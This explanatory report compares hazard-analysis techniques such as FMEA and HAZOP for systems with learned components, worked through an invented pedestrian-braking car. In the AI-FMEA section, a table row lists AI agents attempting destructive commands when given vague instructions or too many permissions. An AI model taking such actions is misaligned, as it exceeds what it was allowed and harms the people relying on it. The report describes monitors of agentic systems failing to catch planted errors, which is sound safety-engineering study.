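# Comparing hazard-analysis techniques for AI-enabled safety-critical systems: FMEA, HAZOP, event trees, Bayesian networks and STPA

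## What do the five techniques do, and why are learned components hard for them?

Engineers do hazard analysis to find out how a system could hurt someone before it does. They do it for aircraft, chemical plants, reactors, medical devices and cars, preferably while the design can still change. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists hazard analysis as the first of eight steps. The next seven are estimating how likely and how severe each hazard is, adding safeguards, writing safety requirements, designing the system, testing it, monitoring it in use and certifying it. A hazard that analysts overlook in the first step gets no safeguard, no requirement and probably no test.

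The five hazard-analysis techniques are failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), event tree analysis, Bayesian networks and System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Engineers first used most of them on hardware and later on hand-written software. Many systems now also contain learned components, whose behaviour engineers fit to data with machine learning instead of writing it by hand.

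### A car that brakes for pedestrians

The example here is an invented car with automatic emergency braking, simpler than any on sale. A camera sends images to the pedestrian detector, which is a neural network, a program whose many numerical settings come from training on example images. The detector marks where it finds a person in each image and attaches a confidence to each mark. A radar separately tracks objects ahead and measures their distance and speed. Software that engineers wrote line by line compares the detector's and radar's outputs and decides whether to brake. The driver can also brake.

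Two losses matter here. The car may strike a pedestrian, or it may brake hard for no reason and be hit from behind. Reducing the risk of one tends to increase the risk of the other. For example, if engineers lower the confidence required for the software to accept a detection, the car detects more pedestrians but also brakes more often for shadows.

A correct detection can also come too late to prevent a collision. At 50 km/h the car covers about 14 metres a second. If half a second passes before the brakes take effect, and the car then slows by 8 metres per second every second, it needs about 19 metres to stop. If the detector first marks a pedestrian at 15 metres, the car hits the person at just under 30 km/h.

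### Hazards, failures and insufficiencies

Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, distinguish losses from hazards. A loss is damage to something people value, such as a life, a vehicle or a mission. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss when conditions around the system are bad enough. In their example, the engineers of a nuclear power plant cannot control the wind and probably cannot move the nearby city, but they can control whether the plant releases radioactive material, so the release is the hazard. One hazard for the emergency-braking car is closing on a person without braking in time, and the other is braking hard on a clear road. Late braking harms nobody if the pedestrian jumps aside, and needless braking harms nobody if no one is following. Both still count as hazards because the designers cannot control what the pedestrian does or whether another vehicle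 is behind.

Failure is a narrower idea. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Failures and Failure Classification*, a set of university teaching slides, give the standard definition: an item loses its ability to perform a required function. Whether an item has failed therefore depends on the requirement. A shutdown valve that must close within 15 seconds has failed if it takes 16, even though it closes. A failure mode is one way of failing. A pump that must deliver 100 to 110 litres a minute can fail by delivering nothing, too little, too much, or a fluctuating flow.

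Safety engineers also sort failures by cause. A random failure comes from wear or other physical degradation, as when a solder joint in the radar cracks. Its timing is unpredictable, but engineers can measure the failure rate over many thousands of radars. A systematic failure comes from the design, the software or the training, and it recurs whenever the same conditions recur. If a programmer's mistake makes the braking software discard radar tracks on tight bends, every copy of the car will do so until somebody changes the code. A second computer running the same code won't help, because it will fail at the same moment. Lundteigen and Rausand point to duplicated mistakes of this kind as a source of common-cause failures, in which one condition makes several parts fail together.

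IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, classifies all software failures as systematic. Probability still has a place in the analysis of software. The chapter *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* explains that a program that fails on a certain input will fail on it every time, but that input may occur at random.

Accidents can also happen when nothing fails. Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft that landed on a very wet runway. Its software blocked the thrust reversers, which slow the aircraft after touchdown, until it detected signs that the aircraft was on the ground, including weight on the wheels and wheel speed. The wheels hydroplaned and those signs did not appear, so the software, working as its designers intended, kept the reversers blocked, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway into a small hill.

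The car industry calls this sort of cause a functional insufficiency, meaning a shortfall in performance or specification that causes a hazard although nothing has broken. The term comes from ISO's international standard *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), which says the shortfall can lie in the description of what the whole vehicle should do, or in the specification or performance of an electronic part within it. The standard gives failure to perceive the surroundings correctly as one example, and singles out machine learning as an area where such causes matter.

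If the detector overlooks a person in a dark coat at dusk while the camera, cables and processor all work, that is a functional insufficiency. ISO concedes that it could also be read literally as a systematic failure, since the same image will produce the same miss again. The practical difference is where engineers look for the problem. Under older functional-safety practice, they assume the intended function is safe and look for departures from it, but the detector's miss doesn't depart from anything in a written specification.

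### Five starting points

*Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (Neurohr, Saager et al., 2025) profiles all five techniques as candidates for analysing the control rooms of automated ships. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) compares several of them for use on advanced AI. The techniques differ most in what the analyst starts with.

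| Technique | Starting point | Direction of reasoning | Numbers? | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMEA | A component and its failure modes | Forward, to the effect on the system | Scores for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, which the team multiplies into a ranking | 1940s, US military |
| HAZOP | A deviation from what the design intended | Back to causes and forward to consequences | No | 1970s, chemical industry |
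| Event tree analysis | An initiating event | Forward, through the success or failure of each barrier | Yes, if every branch has a probability | Late 1960s and 1970s, nuclear power |
| Bayesian network | A network of variables that influence one another | Either way, from cause to effect or from effect to cause | Yes | 1980s, artificial intelligence |
| STPA | Control loops, drawn after the losses and hazards | From losses back to dangerous commands and their causes | No | Early 2000s, aerospace |

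The date for STPA is approximate. Leveson (2003) was already applying it to a public water system, in work that NASA partly paid for.

For the emergency-braking car, an FMEA team would ask what happens if the detector delivers no output. A HAZOP team would ask what happens if the detector's report of a pedestrian comes late. An event-tree analyst would start with a missed pedestrian and ask in turn whether the radar, the software or the driver prevents a collision. Someone building a Bayesian network would draw darkness as a variable with arrows to both the detector and the driver. An STPA analyst would start with the braking command and ask when giving or withholding it would be dangerous.

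A sixth method, the fault tree, often accompanies these. It is a diagram that works back from an unwanted event to the combinations of failures that could cause it, joined by AND and OR. For example, "the car does not brake for a pedestrian" might require that the detector misses the person AND the software disregards the radar track AND the driver does not react. Analysts often pair fault trees with event trees, as Touzet and colleagues describe. The event tree shows what happens after an initiating event, and the fault trees supply the probability that each barrier fails.

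Leveson and Thomas argue that FMEA, which divides a system into components, and HAZOP and event trees, which follow chains of events, give sound results only if the pieces behave the same way alone as they do together and no feedback runs between them. Leveson and Thomas developed STPA, so they have a stake in the argument, but readers can test it on the car. After a year of watching the car brake for itself, a driver may look at the road less than they would without the system. ISO includes inattention in partly automated cars among its examples of how users contribute to hazards. A better detector may therefore make the driver a less reliable backup, and an analysis that examines detector and driver separately could easily miss this.

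### What is different about a learned component

Nobody can define in pixels what a pedestrian looks like, so engineers collect images, people draw a box around each pedestrian, and engineers train the network to match the boxes. The National Academies therefore treat the training examples as the component's specification. This specification is never complete, because no one can collect every possible input. For inputs the examples don't cover, safety depends on an assumption of smoothness, which is that an input between two training examples should get an answer between theirs. Some learning algorithms have difficulty satisfying this assumption.

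This is a problem for any technique that begins from an intended function. The pump was required to deliver 100 to 110 litres a minute, but unless someone has decided what the detector should output for a child in a dinosaur costume, or for a life-size photograph of a man on the side of a bus, nobody can say whether it failed. The boxes may also be wrong. If annotators skipped people sitting at bus stops, they accidentally specified that such people are not pedestrians. The National Academies describe an approach that partly solves this problem. It starts from a catalogue of situations, such as a right turn across a crossing, and sets data requirements and accuracy targets for each one. An analyst can then check the detector against the targets for each situation, though not against a requirement for each image.

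The detector's errors also depend on what is in front of the camera, whereas a cracked solder joint disables the radar no matter who is crossing the road. The detector does worse on people who are far away, in the dark, in fog or partly behind a parked van. It does worse again on kinds of people who were rare in the training images, because training favours common cases. It may also have learned the wrong cue. The National Academies mention a system for telling bears from dogs that treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear. A pedestrian detector could similarly rely on zebra crossings and do badly on people who cross elsewhere. The single worksheet entry "misses a pedestrian" therefore covers many different misses, each with its own triggering conditions, which the analysts have to think of themselves. Some of these conditions also affect the driver. Dusk darkens both the camera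 image and the driver's view, so the driver is a weaker barrier when the detector is more likely to fail.

An engineer who wants to know how the radar can fail can examine the antenna, the amplifier and the processor in turn, because each has a known job. The detector can't be examined this way. Touzet and colleagues observe that today's advanced AI models come out of an optimisation over billions or trillions of dimensions, rather than being assembled from parts that people designed and can interpret one by one. They are writing about far larger models than a pedestrian detector, but the same applies here, because the detector's settings come from the same sort of fitting and no engineer assigned a job to any of them. Some tools show which region of an image drove a particular output, and they can expose a reliance on zebra crossings, but they don't break the network down into parts with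 known jobs. In practice the analyst treats the whole network as one box and works from its outputs.

Finally, a learned component's behaviour can change when the inputs in use differ from those in training, which is called distribution shift. The effect can be large even if the network itself never changes. Suppose, with invented figures, that the detector misses 1 per cent of pedestrians by day and 10 per cent at night. It misses 1.9 per cent overall for a commuter who meets 10 per cent of pedestrians at night, but 6.4 per cent for a taxi driver who meets 60 per cent of them at night. A radar's wear may also depend on how people use the car, but seldom this directly.

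Developers also change learned components deliberately. New things keep appearing on the road, and the National Academies regard it as a requirement that systems in such open settings have a continuing process for noticing them, collecting data and retraining. When electric scooters appear, for example, the manufacturer retrains the detector on pictures of people riding them. Retraining can alter settings throughout the network, and nothing guarantees that the new version handles wheelchairs as well as the old one did. The chapter *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* treats changed software as a new item rather than a repaired one. This seems the only prudent view of a retrained network, and it would mean that the hazard analysis of the old detector does not automatically cover the new one.

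### Four points of comparison

An engineer choosing a technique for this car would want to know four things about it. The first is whether it finds accidents that need several causes at once, such as a missed detection, a wet road and a driver glancing at a phone, or only those that follow from a single fault. The second is how well it traces propagation, the path of an error from the detector's output through the braking software to the wheels, including the places where a barrier could stop it. The third is whether it estimates probabilities, and whether such an estimate means much when the miss rate is three times as high for a taxi driver as for a commuter. The fourth is how much documentation the team needs before it starts, how much it must write, and how much of that it must revise each time the manufacturer retrains the detector.

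## Can FMEA list the ways a learned component fails?

An FMEA team can list most of the wrong outputs of a learned component. A pedestrian detector, for example, can be wrong about a person in a limited number of ways. The conditions that cause those outputs are much harder to list. The FMEA worksheet has a column for causes, but FMEA includes no method for identifying them.

In *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, Barsalou (2022) traces FMEA to a 1949 US military standard. Ford brought it to the car industry in the 1970s, and it is now compulsory there.

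### Filling in the worksheet

The team, which comes from several departments, first draws the system as blocks, with arrows for whatever passes between them. For the emergency-braking car, the blocks are the camera, detector, radar, braking software and brakes. The team takes one block at a time and writes down its function. The detector's function might be "mark every person in the image, in the right place, within a tenth of a second". Any way the detector can fall short of that is a failure mode.

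For each failure mode, the team looks one level down for causes and one level up for effects. The same fault can be a cause or an effect, depending on which block the team is analysing. For example, a smeared image is an effect when the team analyses the camera lens and a cause when it analyses the detector.

Next the team notes the existing controls, which either prevent the cause or reveal it, and scores severity, occurrence and detection from 1 to 10. Severity is 10 if the failure may endanger someone without warning and 1 if hardly anyone would notice it. Occurrence is higher the more often the cause arises. The detection score, which is unrelated to detecting pedestrians, rates how well the engineers' tests and inspections would catch the cause or the failure. A 10 means they would almost certainly miss it. Multiplying the three scores gives the risk priority number (RPN), which runs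 from 1 to 1,000.

Here are three rows for the pedestrian detector, with invented scores (S for severity, O for occurrence, D for detection):

| Failure mode | Possible cause | Effect on the car | S | O | D | RPN | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrian | Few training images of people in dark clothes at dusk | The software gets no report from the camera side, and the car may hit the person | 10 | 6 | 7 | 420 | Collect and label dusk images; test on dusk images |
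| False pedestrian | Few training images of person-shaped shadows | The car brakes hard on a clear road, and the vehicle behind may hit it | 8 | 5 | 4 | 160 | Require a mark in several successive images before braking |
| Right object, wrong place | Annotators drew boxes carelessly | The software takes a person in the lane to be on the pavement and brakes late | 10 | 4 | 6 | 240 | Redraw the boxes; compare positions with the radar's |

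The team starts with the highest number, gives each action an owner and a deadline, and rescores the row once the action is complete. In the first row, new training images should lower the occurrence score and new test images the detection score. Severity stays at 10 because neither action makes the collision less severe. Barsalou observes that severity usually falls only if the engineers change the concept, for instance by capping the car's speed at night.

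### What the risk priority number hides

Suppose the new images work and the team rescores the missed pedestrian at 10 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 5 for detection. The RPN drops from 420 to 100. Suppose the car also has a dashboard warning light that sometimes flickers at shadows, and the team scores that failure 4, 5 and 5. Its RPN is also 100, so a team that works by RPN has no reason to deal with the potentially fatal failure before the annoying one.

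The flaw comes from giving the three scores equal weight, so a failure with a fatal effect can get a low RPN if testing is good. Engineers knew about this, and the older practice already required attention to any failure mode with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its RPN (Quality Digest, 2020).

In 2019 the American and German car-industry bodies, AIAG and VDA, published a joint FMEA handbook that replaces the RPN with "action priority". The team looks up its three scores in a table that gives a priority of high, medium or low, with most weight on severity, less on occurrence and least on detection. For a high-priority row, the team must improve something or write down a strong reason why the present controls are enough. For a medium-priority row it should do one or the other, and for a low-priority row it doesn't have to do anything. In the version of the table that Barsalou prints, the rescored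 missed pedestrian is medium priority and the flickering light is low.

Barsalou also compared the two systems on 10,000 simulated combinations of scores. Of these, 5,141 had an RPN of at least 100, but the table rated only 3,199 as high. An RPN of 100 is a common threshold for action, although Barsalou advises against thresholds. A team using it would have missed 249 of the combinations that the table rated high. The simulated combinations were spread evenly over the scales, unlike the rows of a real worksheet, so the proportions are weak evidence about any actual product.

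The table does not help a team whose scores are guesses. With severity 10 and occurrence 2, the missed pedestrian is low priority if the detection score is 4, medium if it is 5 or 6, and high if it is 7. What the handbook demands for the most dangerous row in the worksheet therefore depends on a three-point difference in a score for how good the tests are, and that score is hard to give honestly for a learned component. If nobody thought to collect dusk images for training, probably nobody collected them for testing either. The same missing data then causes the failure and lets the detector pass its tests, so the team gives itself a good detection score.

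### Analysing what the model puts out

The three rows above came from asking how a box drawn around a person can be wrong. The AIAG-VDA handbook has a more systematic prompt, a list of seven ways a function can fail: it can be absent, partial, degraded over time, intermittent, unintended, excessive or delayed.

In *Extending the function failure modes taxonomy for intelligent systems with embedded AI*, Campean, Yildirim and colleagues (2024) tried this list on a camera and neural network that read speed-limit signs for a car's cruise control. The network outputs the speed limit and the distance to where it begins. Distance is continuous, so it can be excessive. The speed limit comes from a fixed set of categories, so the researchers dropped "excessive" and "degraded" for that output, since reading 80 for 50 is wrong rather than excessive. They added "early" because teams would otherwise file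 a premature output under different headings.

The list is also useful for the pedestrian detector. A missed pedestrian is an absent function, and a false one is an unintended function. "Intermittent" suggests a row that the table above lacks, in which the detector marks a person in one image, misses them in the next and marks them again in the third. If the braking software waits for several consecutive marks, as the action in the second row recommends, this flicker could stop the car from braking at all. "Delayed" suggests another missing row, for a correct mark that comes when the person is only 15 metres away. Campean and colleagues analysed a proposed feature on paper, so their study shows that the categories fit a learned component, but not that teams who use them find more failures.

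They also stress that a team must measure a failure in the same unit as the function. For "wrong place", someone must specify how many centimetres of error the braking software can tolerate, and at what distance. Engineers can work this out from the braking software and the width of the lane, which is easier than specifying what a pedestrian looks like.

Rick Salay and co-workers built an FMEA for classifiers in 2019. The survey *Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) describes their method, CFMEA, as identifying a perception model's failure modes and the risk level of each. The risk level is hard to assign because a missed or false object is dangerous close to the car but may be harmless far away, as Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues explain in *The missing link* (2021). "Missed pedestrian" therefore has no single severity. The team can score the worst case, which gives nearly every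 row a severity of 10, or split the row by situation.

Splitting quickly produces too many rows to manage. Three failure modes at four distances, in three kinds of light and with three degrees of obstruction, make 108 rows for one component, and accounting for clothing, rain or wheelchairs would add more. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018) describes the same difficulty for driverless vehicles in general. Analysts need a complete or at least representative set of scenes to judge the effect of a failure, and it is difficult to know when they have one.

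FMEA is easier to apply to hardware than to a learned component because an analyst can examine hardware one part at a time. *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020), for example, applies FMEA to the camera itself. For a learned detector, analysts must draw the causes in the worksheet from experience, test results and imagination.

A learned component can produce a dangerous output without failing. In *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, Smith, Denney and Pai (2020) describe a lane-keeping system that correctly locates a line on the road and accurately measures the distance to it, but the line is an old one that roadworkers have replaced, so the car steers into the next lane. In another example, a drone has learned to avoid collisions by banking left. This is a good manoeuvre except when the drone meets another aircraft head-on,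 because the rules of the air then require both to bank right.

An analyst who starts by asking how the component can fail may miss both cases. Smith and colleagues therefore sort outputs by whether developers expected them and whether they are accurate, and look for hazards in all four combinations. They intend this to be used alongside FMEA. It seems to add little work, since the team only has to ask whether the car could still do harm by acting on each correct output.

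### Analysing how the model was made

The other approach treats a trained model like a manufactured part. Factories have long used process FMEA, in which a team goes through the steps of manufacture and asks what could go wrong at each. *Introducing the ML FMEA* (2025), a slide presentation by the self-driving truck developer Torc Robotics, centers on the idea that a model is also the output of a process.

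Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, from Torc and the testing company TÜV Rheinland, set out the method in full in the paper *Introducing The ML FMEA*. They divide machine learning into eleven steps: requesting data, collecting it, ingesting it, validating it, preprocessing it, training the model, tuning it, analysing it, deploying it, validating it, and analysing feedback from its use. For each step they give failure modes and matching controls. This is the second step, data collection, with examples added for the pedestrian detector:

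| What can go wrong | Control | Example for the pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| The data are incomplete or insufficient | Sample widely, and include edge cases and rare events | The recordings contain hardly anyone in dark clothes at dusk |
| Data collected by hand are wrong, or do not match the request | Automate collection and monitor it for anomalies | Engineers asked for wet roads at night, and the drivers recorded dry ones |
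| Collection is late or slow, so the data are out of date | Set limits on place, season, time of day and weather | All the pedestrians are in summer clothes, and the car goes on sale in winter |

The worksheet keeps the usual columns for severity, occurrence, detection and RPN. Schmitt and colleagues have already filled in the failure modes and controls, so a team can use it as a checklist and, after an accident, to look for the step that went wrong.

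Several entries apply directly to the detector's problems. Under model validation, the warning is that a test set derived from the training data gives false confidence, and the prescribed control is an independent test set. That control addresses the blind spot shared by training and testing, provided that somebody plans the two image collections separately rather than splitting one collection in half. Under deployment, the advice is not to let a model keep learning in use, because it could then change in ways nobody has validated.

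Other entries are weaker. The proposed control for choosing the wrong learning algorithm is to optimise the training settings, which will not correct the choice. The control for inadequate feature engineering (turning raw data into useful inputs for the model) is to document the transformations, which helps someone find the mistake later but doesn't prevent it. Labelling has no step of its own, although the boxes that people draw are a large part of the detector's specification. It comes up only under preprocessing, in a medical example about cleaning faulty labels. An analyst using this checklist could easily miss that annotators had skipped everybody at bus stops.

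The two approaches fit together. Pai (2019), one of the three researchers behind the lane-keeping example, connected them in *Failure Modes in ML*, a mailing-list post about a published list of machine-learning failures. Some items on the list were failures of the component and others were failures of the steps in building it, and Pai noted that the process failures could cause the component failures. "Few images of people at dusk" is therefore a cause in the output worksheet and a failure mode in the process worksheet.

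A team that links the process row to the output row can carry the severity score across. The team can't judge how serious incomplete data are from the process row alone, but the output row shows that the car may hit someone. The link also helps the team find causes, because going through the eleven steps can reveal some that it might not think of by looking only at the detector's mistakes.

### From one component to a network

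*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) proposes extending FMEA to AI systems with many more parts than a braking car. Its "AI-FMEA" covers simpler models as well as AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. It places failures at four levels: a technical component; the operational loop in which the system senses, decides and acts; an agent's behaviour; and the network of agents and its governance.

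Their worksheet has twelve failure modes, several of which span two or three levels. These four show the range:

| Level | Failure mode | Typical causes | Warning signs | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, component | Drift | New users, sensors or policies | More errors on a fixed set of check cases | Monitor for drift and evaluate again |
| 2, operational loop | Corrupted or outdated memory | Stored information never expires, and nobody resolves contradictions | The agent reuses stale facts | Filter what goes into memory and let it expire |
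| 2–3, loop and conduct | Unsafe actions | Vague instructions, too many permissions | The agent attempts a destructive command | Minimal permissions, an independent check, human confirmation |
| 4, network | Loss of information between agents | Each agent summarises for the next | Critical facts vanish after a handover | Fixed formats, quotations from the source, fewer handovers |

The worksheet has no severity, occurrence or detection scores, so a team that wanted to know which row to fix first would have to add a ranking. The column of warning signs is useful for learned components, however, because their behaviour can deteriorate after release when the world changes. The first row already applies to the pedestrian detector, but the rows about memory, permissions and handovers would matter only if the manufacturer gave the car an AI agent.

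Pan and colleagues also describe a kind of accident that a component list handles badly. An AI assistant for maintenance workers retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. No component seems to have failed when examined alone. They address this by writing failures of loops and networks into the worksheet in advance. This works for interactions that somebody has already noticed, such as those in the twelve rows, but the analyst must still think of any others.

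Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, borrowed severity classes to decide which monitoring alerts from a system of AI agents already in operation deserved a person's attention. They ran an early-stage auditing system 220 times on 120 bundles of documents, some of which contained planted errors. Fixed rules sent 243 critical findings to human investigators and left 10,210 marginal ones to automatic tracking, which cut the reviewers' load by a factor of 43.

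The monitors, however, could not distinguish documents with planted errors from clean ones, because defects in how the system's stages fitted together masked the difference. Ranking by severity saved labour but covered only what the monitors had detected.

### Does a hardware technique transfer?

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that FMEA is the wrong tool for AI for two reasons. First, hardware techniques rely on measurements of random failures. Engineers know what a part should do, how long it lasts on average and how long a repair takes. Software failures are systematic, and Khlaaf considers it technically infeasible to measure software safety as if the failures were random. Second, FMEA concentrates on defects in components, so it misses failures that emerge only in the whole system. Khlaaf adds that the term "software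 FMEA" may have misled people, because it usually refers to work on programmable controllers and chips, which are much closer to hardware.

The first part is too strong for FMEA as car makers practise it. A team needs failure rates to calculate a probability, but the occurrence score is a rating from 1 to 10 that the team may base on judgement. Causes need not be random either. Barsalou's examples include a circuit whose designer put two components so close together that they short out. This failure is systematic because every copy of the circuit has the same spacing.

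Process FMEA is even further from measured hardware, because its rows describe steps in people's work. Schmitt and colleagues can ask whether the data collectors forgot to include winter conditions without knowing the average life of a neural network. The ML FMEA appeared two years after Khlaaf's paper and is a fairly good answer to the complaint about failure rates.

The occurrence score still doesn't mean much, though. A welding robot makes thousands of joints, so the factory can count the bad ones, and each bad joint affects one car. A manufacturer may train a detector only a few times a year and install the result in every car it sells. The training images for a given version either include enough people at dusk or don't, so there is no failure rate to count. A score of 3 for "incomplete data" is therefore an opinion about how careful the team is, but the RPN multiplies it by the severity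 and detection scores as if it were a count.

A harder problem is that engineers can follow a good process and still not know what the model has learned. Khlaaf notes that a machine-learning model's design determines how it learns but not what it will learn, and that rigorous development methods are for reducing risk, not identifying it. Engineers could carry out all eleven steps properly and still get a detector that relies on zebra crossings. Step eight, in which they study the model's errors, might expose this, but only if the images they study include people crossing elsewhere. Analysing the process therefore cannot replace analysing the outputs. There is also little evidence yet of how much the process version helps, and Schmitt and colleagues say that a worked proof of concept is still to come.

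The second part of Khlaaf's objection still holds almost entirely. Dividing the work into steps, as process FMEA does, reveals no more about how the finished components interact than dividing the car into blocks. FMEA also normally considers one failure at a time, so it misses combinations of failures. Khlaaf writes that FMEA belongs inside a broader framework that covers the behaviour of the whole system, such as the US military's system-safety standard. That is a reasonable place for it, and Schmitt and colleagues also say that their method, the ML FMEA, should not be used alone.

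The broader framework would have to account, for example, for a driver who grows less attentive as the detector improves. In the FMEA row for a missed pedestrian, a team would probably list the driver as an existing safeguard. But after the team lowers the detector's occurrence score, no step in the FMEA procedure requires it to reassess the driver.

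## What do HAZOP guide words find in a learned component?

Unlike an FMEA team, a HAZOP team starts with what the design should achieve. It then uses a fixed list of short prompts, called guide words, to think of ways the system could depart from that. With a learned component, the guide words work well on the outputs and on the scene in front of the camera, but badly on the layers of the network.

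### Joining guide words to attributes

The team agrees on the scope of the study and divides the system into nodes, such as a length of pipe in a chemical plant. For each node, it lists the things that can vary, called attributes, such as flow, temperature or pressure. It then combines every guide word with every attribute. "More" and "temperature" give a temperature that is too high, and "reverse" and "flow" give a liquid running backwards. The team drops the combinations that make no sense and treats the rest as deviations. For each deviation, it records the causes, the consequences, the existing safeguards and any action needed. *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (Guiochet, 2016) describes the guide words as a way to start a discussion, so it hardly matters which of them leads the team to a particular hazard.

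The standard list suits chemical plants. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* rejected unmodified HAZOP for vehicles because the standard has no guide words for the tasks of automated driving. Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, reinterpreted the standard words for systems that use machine learning to perceive their surroundings, and added one:

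| Guide word | Standard meaning | Meaning for a perception system |
|---|---|---|
| No | Nothing intended happens | Misses something relevant |
| More | Quantitative increase | Reports more things than are relevant |
| Less | Quantitative decrease | Reports fewer things than are relevant |
| As well as | The intended result, with additions | Reports something that is not there |
| Part of | Only some of the intended result | Misses something that is there |
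| Other than | Something quite different happens | Gives the wrong class, such as a fixed object for a pedestrian |
| Reverse | The logical opposite | Gets a direction wrong, such as walking towards the car for walking away |
| Early | Sooner than intended | Reports an object sooner than safety requires, perhaps causing a needless reaction |
| Late | Later than intended | Reports an object too late for safe behaviour |
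| Intermittent | (new) | Reports an object in some images and not others, or keeps changing its class |

Several rows overlap, and Molloy and McDermid think that experience may reduce some of them to "false positive" and "false negative".

The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 illustrates "late" and "intermittent". Its software recognised the danger of a collision only 1.2 seconds before impact. In the preceding seconds it had repeatedly changed its classification of her. These changes were so dangerous because the software discarded the record of her movement each time, and at one point it predicted that she would travel along the left-turn lanes rather than across the road. To fill in the consequences column, a HAZOP team therefore needs somebody who knows the software that receives the learned component's output.

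For the emergency-braking car, one node is the link from the pedestrian detector to the braking software. It carries a list of marks, each with a box and a confidence. Suppose that the software ignores marks below a set confidence. It also works out where a person is standing from the bottom edge of the box, and looks for a radar track at that spot. Here are five deviations:

| Guide word and attribute | Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence | Action |
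|---|---|---|---|---|
| No + marks | No mark for a person in the road | A parked van hides most of the person | The software has only the radar track | At short range, brake on a strong radar track alone |
| More + confidence | High confidence in a mark that is wrong | A life-size photograph on the back of a bus | The car brakes hard, because the radar finds a real object (the bus) in the same place | Check the size and speed of the radar track |
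| Less + confidence | A correct mark with low confidence | Rain on the lens | The software ignores the mark | Keep weak marks and compare them over several images |
| Part of + box | The box covers only the head and chest | A parked car hides the legs | The software places the person too far away and finds no radar track there | Search for tracks at nearer distances too |
| Late + arrival | The mark arrives half a second after the image | Other programs are using the processor | At 50 km/h, the car is 7 metres closer than the mark implies | Time-stamp each mark and correct for its age |

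In the "less" and "part of" rows, the detector has found the person, so an FMEA team that looked only at the detector could count both as successes. The danger comes from the rule that the braking software applies to the mark. A HAZOP team is more likely to notice it because the node is the link between the detector and the braking software.

### An underwater vehicle at three levels

These rows say little about why the detector is wrong. Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, tried to extend HAZOP to that question. Their method, HILLS, repeats the analysis at three levels. They applied it to an underwater vehicle that finds a dock and enters it by itself, using cameras and an object-detection network called YOLO. At the level of the whole vehicle, a team can write "misclassification" as a cause, but it has no node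 at which to ask how the model came to misclassify. The other two levels supply those nodes, for a total of eleven:

| Level | Nodes |
|---|---|
| System | User; hardware components; data transmission |
| Machine-learning lifecycle | Data collection; labelling; data preprocessing; hyperparameter setting; model deployment; localisation |
| Inside the model | Feature extraction; object detection |

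Hyperparameters are settings that engineers choose before training. Localisation seems out of place in the middle row, because the vehicle does it under water, while the other five nodes are steps in building and releasing the model.

Qi and colleagues redefined three guide words for the lifecycle level. "Part of" means an incomplete structure, definition or setting, and "less" and "more" mean amounts of data instead of water. They also added five words for the two lower levels: "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "incapable" (some of the data cannot be labelled) and "perturbed" (an attacker has altered the data). They call a problem at these levels a latent hazard because it cannot cause harm until it affects the hardware.

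One chain runs from a labelling mistake to the vehicle's movement:

1. At the labelling node, "wrong" gives "wrong label": a person labels an image incorrectly.
2. The latent hazard is low prediction accuracy, since the model has learned from incorrect examples.
3. In the water, the model misclassifies an object. Qi and colleagues list misclassification among the possible causes of crashes and of failures to turn at an obstacle.
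4. The vehicle follows an erratic trajectory, which they define as moving into an unsafe area.

The team can break the chain by checking the labels, requiring a minimum reliability for the objects that matter most, or making the vehicle keep its distance when it is uncertain.

The last step requires some inference, because the rows printed in the paper attribute the erratic trajectory to missing or corrupted sensor data, not to misclassification. The proposed rule for connecting levels would not reveal this chain either. Qi and colleagues suggest looking for shared guide words, so that "no localisation" in the lifecycle prompts the team to consider a link with "no action" in the system. By that rule, "wrong label" would be linked with "wrong value" in data transmission, for which the printed hazard is loss of communication. They concede that the rule works only if the experts happen to choose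 identical words, and they also sketch a Bayesian network for the connections, but for now someone who understands the vehicle has to trace the chain.

### Do guide words make sense for network layers?

For a network of up to five layers, HILLS makes each layer a node. For a larger one, the team groups the layers into blocks by function, as Qi and colleagues did for the underwater vehicle. Their printed results from inside the model all concern feature extraction, the part of the network that picks out useful patterns in the image:

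| Deviation | Latent hazard | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imprecise extraction | Wrong outputs | Too few layers | Use a deeper network |
| Wrong extraction | Wrong outputs | Wrong hyperparameters | Use tools that explain a model's outputs to locate the fault |
| Wrong extraction | Wrong outputs | Unsuitable size for the filters that scan the image | Match the filter size to the dataset |
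| Wrong extraction | "Dying ReLU": units get stuck at zero | Training adjusts the network in steps that are too large | Choose a suitable step size |
| Wrong extraction | Loss of image information | Unsuitable settings for pooling, which condenses the image data | Change the type of pooling or consider removing it |

All these causes are choices engineers made when designing or training the model, so most of them could go under "hyperparameter setting" one level up. The word "wrong" also helps little here, because nobody has decided what a particular layer should extract, whereas an engineer knows how much liquid should flow through each length of pipe. The team can call an extraction wrong only after seeing the network produce a wrong output.

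The row about stuck units is a partial exception. A unit that outputs zero for every image contributes nothing, and an engineer can see this without knowing what the unit was supposed to detect. Combining "less" with "number of active units" would therefore give a sensible deviation. Guide words can apply to measurable properties of a layer, and to settings such as the size of the training steps, but not to the meaning of what the layer has learned.

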